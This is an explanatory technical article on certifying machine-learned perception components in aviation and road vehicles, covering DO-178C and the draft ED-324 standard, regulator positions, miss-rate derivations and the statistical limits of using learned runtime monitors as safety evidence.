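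### How severity sets the target

An aircraft's safety assessment lists the ways each function can fail and how bad the consequences would be. The worse the consequences, the lower the permitted failure rate and the stricter the rules for any software that could cause the failure. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a level for each degree of severity:

| Severity | Typical consequence | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
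|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | much heavier workload, perhaps minor injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | slightly heavier workload, inconvenience | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |

(Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has no objectives.)

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies to large aeroplanes and comes from Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, AMC 25.1309. According to the European text, serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave all the systems together an allowance of 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per flight hour. The regulators assumed, arbitrarily by their own account,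 that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing, because an aircraft type would have to fly for about three billion hours without the failure to demonstrate the rate with 95% confidence. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

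Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require more rigorous development instead, so software has no failure-rate target of its own. Software does not wear out or fail at random, but it repeats a programming mistake whenever the same situation arises. Level A therefore describes how carefully people developed and checked a program, not how often it fails.

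### What DO-178C requires

Suppose a small program reads the car's speed and the predicate `sign`, and commands the brakes. To satisfy DO-178C, its developers would first write requirements at two levels. High-level requirements describe what the program does, such as "the program shall command braking within 0.2 seconds if a stop sign is in view and the car is moving". Low-level requirements, such as "if `speed` > 0 and `sign` = 1, set `brake` to 1", are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

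The developers also record traces that link each high-level requirement to its low-level requirements, lines of code and tests. A reviewer can follow these traces down from a requirement to check that it was implemented and tested, or up from a line of code to find the requirement that justifies it. This reveals missing functions, as well as code that may do something no requirement specifies.

Tests come from the requirements and include abnormal inputs, such as a negative speed. The developers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For "`speed` > 0 and `sign` = 1", this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one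 with only the speed condition false and one with only the sign condition false.

Coverage helps find code that the requirements don't explain. If a programmer has left in a branch that releases the brakes above 130 km/h, no test based on the requirements will reach it. The coverage measurement shows that the branch never ran, and the developers have to add a requirement or delete the branch.

Developers must also qualify any tool that replaces or reduces one of these steps if nobody checks its output. Qualification means producing evidence that the tool works, under the companion standard DO-330. A tool that measures coverage usually needs qualification because people rely on its result, while a compiler usually doesn't because developers test the code it produces.

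### The stop-sign network, objective by objective

Now suppose the network that computes `sign` has to meet the same objectives:

| What DO-178C requires | Can the stop-sign network meet it? |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Yes. Engineers can require it to find, say, 99% of the signs that face the car within 40 metres. |
| Low-level requirements | No. Training sets the weights, and no document states what they should be. |
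| Traces in both directions | Partly. The code that multiplies and adds traces to the network's design, but the weights have no requirement to trace to. |
| Tests derived from requirements | Yes, but a single missed sign no longer fails the test, because the requirement permits some misses. |
| Structural coverage | Yes, but the result is almost meaningless. |
| Code that fits the computer's memory and time limits | Yes, often easily, because most networks do the same calculations for every picture. |
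| Qualified tools | Yes for conventional tools. Engineers can avoid qualifying the training software if they rely only on checks of the finished network. |

Coverage is meaningless for a neural network because the network has hardly any branches. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage. Even a photograph of an empty field would be enough. If the network has learned to ignore signs with snow on them, that behaviour is spread over thousands of weights that every test uses, so there is no unexecuted line of code to reveal it.

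Writing one low-level requirement for each weight, such as "weight 4,017 shall be 0.031", would satisfy only part of DO-178C. A programmer could write the code from these requirements without further information, and every number in the code would trace to a requirement. But DO-178C also requires reviewers to check that the low-level requirements satisfy the high-level ones, and reviewers can't tell from a weight's value whether the network will find stop signs.

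### Data in place of low-level requirements

NASA researchers suggest treating the training data as the missing layer. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, describe data as instances of the requirements on a model's behaviour. A picture labelled "stop sign" is a requirement for one case. The qualities that reviewers look for in written requirements then become qualities of the dataset:

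- It is relevant if the pictures relate to the network's task and operating environment.
- It is complete if it covers the whole operational design domain, including combinations such as night and rain.
- It is representative if conditions occur in the same proportions as in operation.
- It is accurate if the labels are right.

These aims can conflict. If one road picture in a thousand contains a stop sign, a network trained on a representative dataset may learn to output "no sign" almost every time. Engineers may therefore train on equal numbers of pictures with and without signs. Agogino and colleagues accept this as a useful bias in training data, but a failure rate measured on such a set would need correcting before it applied to the road.

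Coverage can also be measured against requirements instead of code. FLIP takes a requirement in temporal logic and generates an obligation for each basic statement in it, to show how that statement helps to satisfy the requirement. For "always (`sign` → `decelerate`)", one test might satisfy the formula because no sign is in view, and another because a sign is in view and the car slows down. A dataset of empty roads would satisfy only the first obligation. This is much more informative than code coverage, but somebody still has to label the sign, and a single test at a sunny junction could satisfy the second obligation.

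Agogino and colleagues also want evidence that the finished network is robust and that it generalises, meaning that it performs as required on new inputs from its operational design domain. Engineers must repeat the performance checks after converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer. The recommendations do not specify how much of this evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality, and Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that the usual performance measures are hard to relate to safety objectives.

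### From a safety target to a model's miss rate

Pai, one of the NASA report's contributors, works through that relation for an aircraft braking system that recognises "No Entry" signs at airports. A camera takes pictures as the aircraft taxis. If a network detects the sign in at least 6 of 12 pictures, the system confirms the sign and warns the crew. The pilots should see the sign anyway, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

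A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same picture, so it needs an explanation of what its failure probability means. Pai defines it as the total probability of the inputs on which the network is wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(*x*), summed over every input *x* for which *f*(*x*) is incorrect.

The randomness comes from the pictures that the aircraft happens to meet. The derivation then runs as follows:

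1. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the system, divides the allowance among the parts. Missed signs receive 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of what 10⁻³ per hour would allow over an assumed four-hour flight.
2. The aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so the limit becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.
3. At the highest taxiing speed, 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop, including three seconds for the pilot to react. The network has to work from 85 metres away. This leaves about 1.2 seconds for the 12 pictures.
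4. Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one picture, and assume that the misses are independent. The system misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more pictures, which has the probability

   P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12,

   where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* pictures from 12.
5. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the probability of missing a sign down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.
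6. Testers need enough pictures to measure *p* accurately. To limit the chance of an error larger than ε to δ, a standard inequality requires at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent samples. With ε = 0.012, half the margin, and δ = 0.001, that is 26,393.

A system that may miss one sign in 5,000 can therefore use a network that misses one picture in ten. Almost all of this improvement depends on the assumption that misses are independent, which Pai acknowledges is false for consecutive pictures. Pai argues that the assumption only helps to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on realistic sequences.

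The single-picture requirement does need that further check. Suppose 1% of signs are so dirty that the network misses them in every picture, and it misses the others in 9% of pictures. Its overall miss rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09, or 9.9%, which meets the requirement. But the system misses at least 1% of signs, 50 times the limit. Testers would therefore have to check the per-sign limit directly. For 95% confidence, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches with no missed signs. A manufacturer could conceivably collect that many, but this kind of testing is infeasible for a catastrophic failure.

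Pai also assumes that nothing else in the scene looks like a "No Entry" sign, and leaves false detections to later work. A complete derivation would need a second target for needless warnings or braking.

### ED-324: scope and status

Two standards organisations, EUROCAE and SAE International, are jointly developing a standard that would fill the gaps in DO-178C, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its central idea is learning assurance, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also uses. Under learning assurance, developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model performs well enough on new inputs.

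The standard adds a layer between the system and its software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides about the seventh draft, calls this layer the machine-learning constituent. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. For the stop sign, it might contain the network, the code that resizes each picture, and the code that turns the network's scores into `sign`. The constituent has its own requirements. Developers manage the data, design and train the model, and check it against those requirements. They then implement it under the existing standards for software and hardware, and confirm that it still performs as it did after training.

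The standard's first version covers only frozen models that learned offline from labelled examples. A manufacturer can retrain the stop-sign network and certify the new version, but the network can't keep learning on the road. The emergency braking network of Karsai and colleagues would be excluded because it learned by trial and error. Image encoders such as DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled pictures, would apparently be excluded too. The standard also excludes levels A and B, so developers could not use it for the stop-sign network if a missed sign could kill someone and nothing else in the vehicle would prevent the collision.

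According to the slides, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A network that misses one picture in ten could still count as correct if the requirement allows that error rate. This reading fits the slides, which equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. The certifier's judgement then depends heavily on whether the threshold is right.

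In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information, worked use cases and a report on reinforcement learning have a target date of June 2027.

### What the regulators are doing

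Meanwhile, EASA is writing its own rules, partly to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the proposal as covering systems that assist people or work with them. The proposal includes both supervised and unsupervised learning, so it covers more kinds of learning than ED-324. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

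On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft of its third concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation with little or no human intervention. Under the previous guidance, applicants have to quantify how well a model generalises, test it on independent data and document the whole path from raw data to the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning, and no learned components at levels A or B.

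The FAA has no equivalent set of rules and prefers to learn from individual applications. In one, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, replaced a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes with a small neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, including a description of the operating conditions, the training data and the test results. This is an important precedent, but the task was much easier to specify than recognising a stop sign. As with ACAS Xu, developers could compare the network's answers with those of an existing conventional method.

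Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA worries that ED-324 emphasises the development process too much and the finished model too little. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for certain characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. The characteristics are precision, behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. For the stop-sign network, sensitivity might mean how much the detector's score changes when rain blurs the picture.

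### What proofs can count for

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proofs as evidence for some verification objectives. The requirement must be in a notation with an exact meaning, the developers must justify every assumption, and the method must be sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true. Proofs can replace some tests, such as tests of code against low-level requirements, but developers still have to test the program on the computer that will run it.

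These conditions are a useful standard for proofs about networks. The ACAS Xu property has an exact meaning, but Reluplex may be unsound because of rounding errors. For Xie and colleagues' stop-sign property, developers would have to justify the assumption that the specification network recognises stop signs.

None of this makes network proofs an established route to approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal analysis of neural networks as something that EASA is exploring as a means of compliance. Agogino and colleagues recommend three uses:

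- checking that written requirements are consistent and realizable;
- proving that a network is robust around particular inputs;
- putting a network's measured error rates into a probabilistic model of the whole system, and calculating how often the system meets its requirement.

The last of these avoids analysing millions of weights, but it requires evidence that the measured rates apply in operation. It can also repeat the runway example's mistake about independence if the model treats successive errors as unrelated.

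The rule on tools also applies to verifiers. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but does need it if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output. A network verifier that outputs only "proved" would therefore need qualification. If it also produced a proof that a small program could check, developers could qualify that program instead. Similarly, a language model could draft formal specifications without qualification if somebody checks every formula against the English requirement.

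### What runtime monitors can count for

DO-178C already gives credit for monitors in conventional systems. If a monitor protects against a dangerous failure of some function, the function's software can have a lower level, based on what happens when the function is merely lost. There are three conditions:

1. The monitor's software has the level that corresponds to the worst failure it guards against.
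2. The monitor detects the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions.
3. The failure that makes the function dangerous cannot also disable the monitor.

Suppose a missed stop sign would be catastrophic, but handing control to an attentive driver would be minor. With a suitable level A monitor, the detector might need only level D. A monitor that takes `sign` from the same detector would break the third condition. A learned monitor would need level A too, which ED-324 does not cover.

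Guidance for learned components is less definite. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors and formal methods among the approaches EASA is still exploring. EASA expects applicants to explain how they will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but this in-service surveillance does not by itself lower a component's level. Agogino and colleagues include the monitoring tools Copilot and R2U2 among the methods that can support assurance.

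The FAA-sponsored report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* assesses runtime assurance and contingency management (planning what the aircraft does when something goes wrong). It was published in June 2026 but describes work that ended in September 2024. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring. These recommendations support developing monitors but do not establish a monitor as an accepted means of compliance.

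*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026), another FAA-sponsored report, addresses level A directly. Paul, Prince and colleagues apply an approach called Overarching Properties to a learned system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. Developers argue that the defined behaviour is what people want, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. They don't need to find a substitute for each DO-178C objective, but a certifier has to judge whether their argument is convincing.

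### Road vehicles

Standards for road vehicles already rely more on such arguments. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. For the highest grade, its target rate for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. It recommends but does not require formal verification for software at the two highest grades.

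ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without one, such as when a working camera and a correctly programmed network miss a stop sign behind a branch. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, to reduce the risk and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI, with guidance on datasets and on the assurance argument for a learned component.

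UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, centres on the assurance case. Developers must argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe and have independent assessors examine the argument, but the standard does not prescribe a design or a maximum accident rate. It also requires measurements after deployment that could show a claim to be false. If the case for the stop-sign car claims that the detector finds 99.9% of signs at 40 metres, the manufacturer has to keep checking that figure on the road. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal law does not require them to follow any of these four standards.

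An assurance case can accommodate a learned component more easily than DO-178C can, because it doesn't need a low-level requirement for every piece of code. However, it must still justify each number it contains. Pai reviews research on pedestrian detection in which the assurance case includes a contract that the detector will achieve a stated performance if its inputs meet certain assumptions. Pai finds that this research explains little about how the stated performance follows from the safety objective for the whole car.

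## Can a learned monitor supply that evidence?

Learned monitors can help with less severe hazards and are useful for finding failures, but they can't show that a catastrophic failure is as rare as aviation rules require. Suppose the car's detector misses one stop sign in 1,000, and a second model that watches the same road misses one in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of one in 100,000. Every number in an assurance case needs a justification, and this multiplication is valid only under conditions that are hard to establish.

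### The argument for relying on a monitor

Mavridou and colleagues hope that tools such as their learned monitor will help to remove the obstacles to certifying learned components. They don't spell out how, but for the stop-sign requirement the argument would have to run roughly as follows:

1. The monitor checks the requirement, so it raises an alarm when the car fails to slow down for a stop sign.
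2. Engineers know how often the monitor misses a sign.
3. The monitor's misses are independent of the detector's.
4. The car operates in conditions like those of the tests.
5. Therefore, the share of signs that both models miss is the product of their miss rates.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true.

### Does the monitor check the requirement?

In May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled several times and rolled violently. An onboard monitor checked a data bus for faults and treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The roll rates were real, but the monitor triggered a bus reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified.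 But implausible data, the condition they had chosen, was a poor indicator of a broken bus.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that a property may match the intended event well on some occasions and badly on others, so engineers have to measure the match as a success rate. This applies especially to a learned monitor, which may check that an embedding lies within 0.41 of a reference photograph's when the requirement is about stop signs.

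A reviewer can trace part of the way from the English sentence to the number 0.41. The sentence leads to a formula containing the predicate `sign`, which has reference images and a threshold. If the threshold came from conformal calibration, the reviewer can also trace it to the labelled runs and the chosen error rate α, repeat the calculation, and ask why α is 0.2. The threshold of 0.4 in the NASA rover example cannot be traced this way, because Mavridou and colleagues give no reason for it.

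The trace stops at the encoder. No document explains why a distance below 0.41 should mean that a stop sign is in view, so reviewers have to judge the threshold by the monitor's error rate on labelled images. Reviewers also can't use the trace to find what else makes the predicate true, such as a red advertisement, although finding unintended behaviour is one of the main purposes of tracing in DO-178C.

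Even a partial trace can go out of date. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), an industry interview study, identifies incomplete traceability between assurance claims and changing model behaviour as one result of evolving requirements. If a team replaces the encoder but keeps the threshold, its documents will look complete but describe a predicate the car no longer uses.

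### What failure-free tests can show

Testers can bound a monitor's miss rate even if they observe no misses. Let *p* be the unknown miss rate, and suppose the monitor has no misses in *n* independent trials.

1. The probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. If *p* is so high that this probability is below 5%, the testers can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
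3. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a miss show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%, and 3,000 show that it is at most about 0.1%. The rule also works for hours of operation, because a system with a constant failure rate λ runs for *t* hours without failing with probability e^(−λ*t*). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives an upper bound of λ ≈ 3/*t*.

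The table applies the rule to the aviation targets. The last column assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity | Highest average rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

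Butler and Finelli made the classic argument about such targets in the early 1990s, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program that processes ten inputs a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It processes 360,000 inputs in that time, so its failure probability per input must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, testers would expect to wait about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, for a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

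Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by repairing each error they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a monitor after every failure has the same problem. It can also introduce new errors, so there is even less reason to expect the trend to continue.

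Systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a program gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days by Butler and Finelli's calculation. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that such quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. A simulator could run approaches to stop signs much faster than a car meets them. The results would bound the miss rate only on simulated signs, so someone would still have to show that real signs are no harder.

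### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal calibration may look like a way around these numbers, because it offers a guarantee from only a handful of runs. But the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of *n* calibration scores, with *k* equal to (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up, so it exists only if:

(1 − α)(*n* + 1) ≤ *n*, or equivalently *n* ≥ 1/α − 1.

An error rate of one in 1,000 needs at least 999 runs, and one in a billion needs 999,999,999. Every run must contain a labelled stop sign. Kapoor and colleagues accepted an error rate of one in ten.

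The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With nine runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. The chance that all nine approaches were easy, with scores among the lowest 80% of all possible scores, is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. So about one team in seven that follows the procedure correctly gets a monitor that misses part of a sign's appearance on more than a fifth of approaches.

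To be 95% confident that their own threshold works on at least 90% of approaches, the engineers need enough runs, n, to make 0.9ⁿ less than 0.05. That takes 29 runs, close to the 30 that the rule of three gives. Conformal calibration therefore needs about as much data as ordinary testing to support the same claim about a particular monitor.

A good average can also hide poor performance in some conditions. If one approach in ten is foggy, a monitor that works on 98% of clear approaches but only 20% of foggy ones still averages just over 90%.

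### When the detector and the monitor fail together

If the detector misses one sign in 1,000, it misses 1,000 out of a million. The number of those that the monitor also misses depends on how closely the two models' failures are related:

| Share of the detector's misses that the monitor also misses | Signs missed by both, out of a million | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
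| 50% | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The monitor's overall miss rate can be one in 100 in all three rows. In the second row, for example, it misses 500 of the signs that the detector misses and 9,500 of the rest. Measuring each model separately therefore cannot show which row applies, although the joint miss rate is 50 times as high in the second row as in the first.

Shared failures don't require the models to have copied each other. Littlewood and Rushby explain them by differences in difficulty. Suppose snow covers 1% of signs. The detector misses 9% of the snowy signs and 0.01% of the others, which comes to about one in 1,000 overall. The monitor misses half of the snowy signs and 0.5% of the others, or about one in 100 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the joint miss rate is:

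0.01 × 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200.

Almost all of this comes from the snowy signs. In general, the joint miss rate equals the product of the two miss rates plus the covariance of the signs' difficulty for the two models, which is positive when the same signs tend to be hard for both.

The best-known experiment on shared failures, by Knight and Leveson, used 27 separately written versions of a program. Butler and Finelli report that each version ran on a million inputs and failed on 0.07% of them on average. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Rushby note that combining versions still brought considerable benefits on average, so shared failures don't make a second version useless. Two networks trained on similar road images presumably have at least as much in common as these human-written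 programs did.

Testers can measure how often the monitor fails on the detector's misses, but this saves no work over testing the two together. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 detector misses, all of which the monitor caught, to show that it fails on at most one in 100. The detector misses one sign in 1,000, so collecting 300 misses takes about 300,000 signs. Testing the pair on 300,000 signs without a joint miss would show that the pair misses at most one in 100,000. Testers could collect misses faster by looking for snowy or damaged signs, but those might not represent the signs that the detector misses in ordinary driving.

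Shorter tests can be misleading. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Anyone who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

Engineers can also create a dependence when they try to suppress false alarms. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel on a flight to London, although other tanks still held plenty. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because the main computers had better data. If a learned monitor often raises false alarms, engineers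 may be tempted to ignore it whenever the detector is confident. The monitor would then be useless when the detector is confidently wrong.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby identify a case in which multiplication is legitimate. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might contain no design errors.

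Instead of asking how often the backup fails, Littlewood and Rushby ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Let *p*_A be the probability that the main system fails on a demand, and *p*_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. The argument then runs:

1. The reactor fails to shut down only if both systems fail. If the backup is perfect, this never happens.
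2. The probability of failure is therefore at most the probability that the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. This allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does.
3. The backup is either perfect or imperfect for all demands. Knowing that it is imperfect gives no information about whether the main system will fail on this particular demand.
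4. The two events are therefore independent, and the probability of failure is at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

Hard demands no longer matter, because a perfect backup handles those too. But the people who judge the system may still have doubts that affect both parts, for example about whether the safety requirements are right. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for these common causes:

P(failure) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B

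They consider 10⁻⁵ a plausible value for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*_A and 10⁻² for *p*_B, so the total, *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B, is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If *p*_A and *p*_B both improve to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but *C* keeps the total at about 10⁻⁵.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches a working system, with *C* replaced by the rate of failures from shared parts such as sensors. A monitor with a 10⁻³ probability of imperfection would greatly reduce the risk from missed failures. False alarms need a separate claim, which Littlewood and Rushby suggest may have to be as strong as 10⁻⁶ if a false alarm is dangerous, as it was on Flight 903.

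A learned monitor hardly qualifies as possibly perfect. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a single failure in testing rules out perfection, and the channel then has to be replaced. Learned monitors routinely miss violations in tests, and conformal calibration allows a certain rate of misses by design. For such a monitor *p*_B is 1, so the monitor cannot lower the bound below *p*_A. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels, which may fail but do so extremely rarely. A monitor that misses one sign in 100 fails far too often to qualify as quasi-perfect.

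Even when a learned model passes all its tests, the results can't replace an understanding of how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of critical components, and that this is considered infeasible for machine learning. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they apply this view to perception. A self-driving car acts on a learned model of its surroundings, and on this view nobody can assure that the model is accurate.

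Part of a learned monitor could still be possibly perfect. The program that checks "always (`sign` → `decelerate`)" is tiny, and engineers can generate such programs from formulas with a proof that they are correct. But if the learned predicate misses a sign, even a perfect checker will find no violation. The bound therefore needs a separate term for the predicate's misses, which engineers can estimate only by testing the predicate together with the detector.

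### Does operation resemble the tests?

Both the rule of three and the conformal guarantee assume that the road presents the same mixture of cases as the tests. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, relax this assumption by keeping a separate estimate for each situation, such as fog at dawn. If a component has succeeded *r* times and failed *s* times in a situation, the estimates are:

success rate = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

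uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no data, the estimated success rate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. If the system estimates an 80% chance of fog when a failure occurs, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the fog count and 0.2 to the clear-weather count.

Herd and colleagues applied this to YOLOv12, an object detector that they trained on driving images. These are some of the results for detecting people:

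| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks very precise, but it doesn't show the poor result in fog. That result comes from only 22 people, some of whom may appear in the same picture, so the true rate is uncertain. It is still a good reason to collect more foggy images, or to keep the car off the road in fog until someone has collected them.

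Engineers could track a monitor's success rate in the same way and recalculate the average when conditions change. Suppose a component finds 65% of people in clear weather and 25% in fog. If a car moves to a region where a tenth of the people it meets are in fog, the expected rate is 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 25%, or 61%. Engineers could not calculate this from a single average for the old region.

The method has limits, several of which Herd and colleagues acknowledge. Failures may cluster within a situation, such as among people in dark clothing at night. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, many with hardly any data. Old results count as much as new ones, so the estimates change slowly if performance changes. If the system mistakes clear weather for fog, easy cases will make the estimate for fog too optimistic. The method also provides no estimate for situations that nobody has thought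 of.

The experiment also used human labels to identify missed people, but a car on the road has no such labels. A second model could supply them, but it might miss the same people.

### Uses that need weaker guarantees

For less severe hazards, engineers can test a learned monitor and the component it watches as a pair. This takes about 3,000 failure-free hours for a minor failure condition and about 300,000 for a major one, which a fleet could accumulate. The planned aviation standard would also allow learned components at these levels. Even the monitor that fails on half of the detector's misses would cut the miss rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Engineers would have to weigh that reduction against the harm from false alarms.

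Some researchers want regulators to accept evidence from monitors during operation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes monitors as a kind of run-time certification, which moves part of assurance from design to operation. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), Asaadi, Denney and Pai calculate the probability that an autonomous aviation system has its required properties. They use the result to guide decisions about risk during operation and as part of an assurance case that changes over time. Such evidence can improve the case for a system already in use, but other evidence is needed to justify putting the system into operation.

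In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes combining formal monitors with language models, but reports no experiments. Programs would generate the monitors from formulas, and a language model would predict what is likely to happen next. If a pedestrian is standing near a crossing, for example, the model might predict that the car will soon have to brake, so the monitor could warn earlier. Ferrando presents this as a complement to verification during design, and argues that certification rules would have to change before evidence from operation could count towards certification.

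If a prediction turns out to be unreliable, Ferrando's monitor would ignore it and check only what has happened so far. Ferrando argues that this keeps the monitor correct even when the language model fails. This is true of the formal check, but the system also has to recognise an unreliable prediction in time. If it accepts a wrong prediction, the car could still brake for no reason.

Learned monitors are easier to justify when they search existing recordings. Mavridou and colleagues suggest using theirs to find unusual or risky sequences in unlabelled video. A person can then check each alarm, and a confirmed violation is evidence against the car even if the monitor is unreliable.

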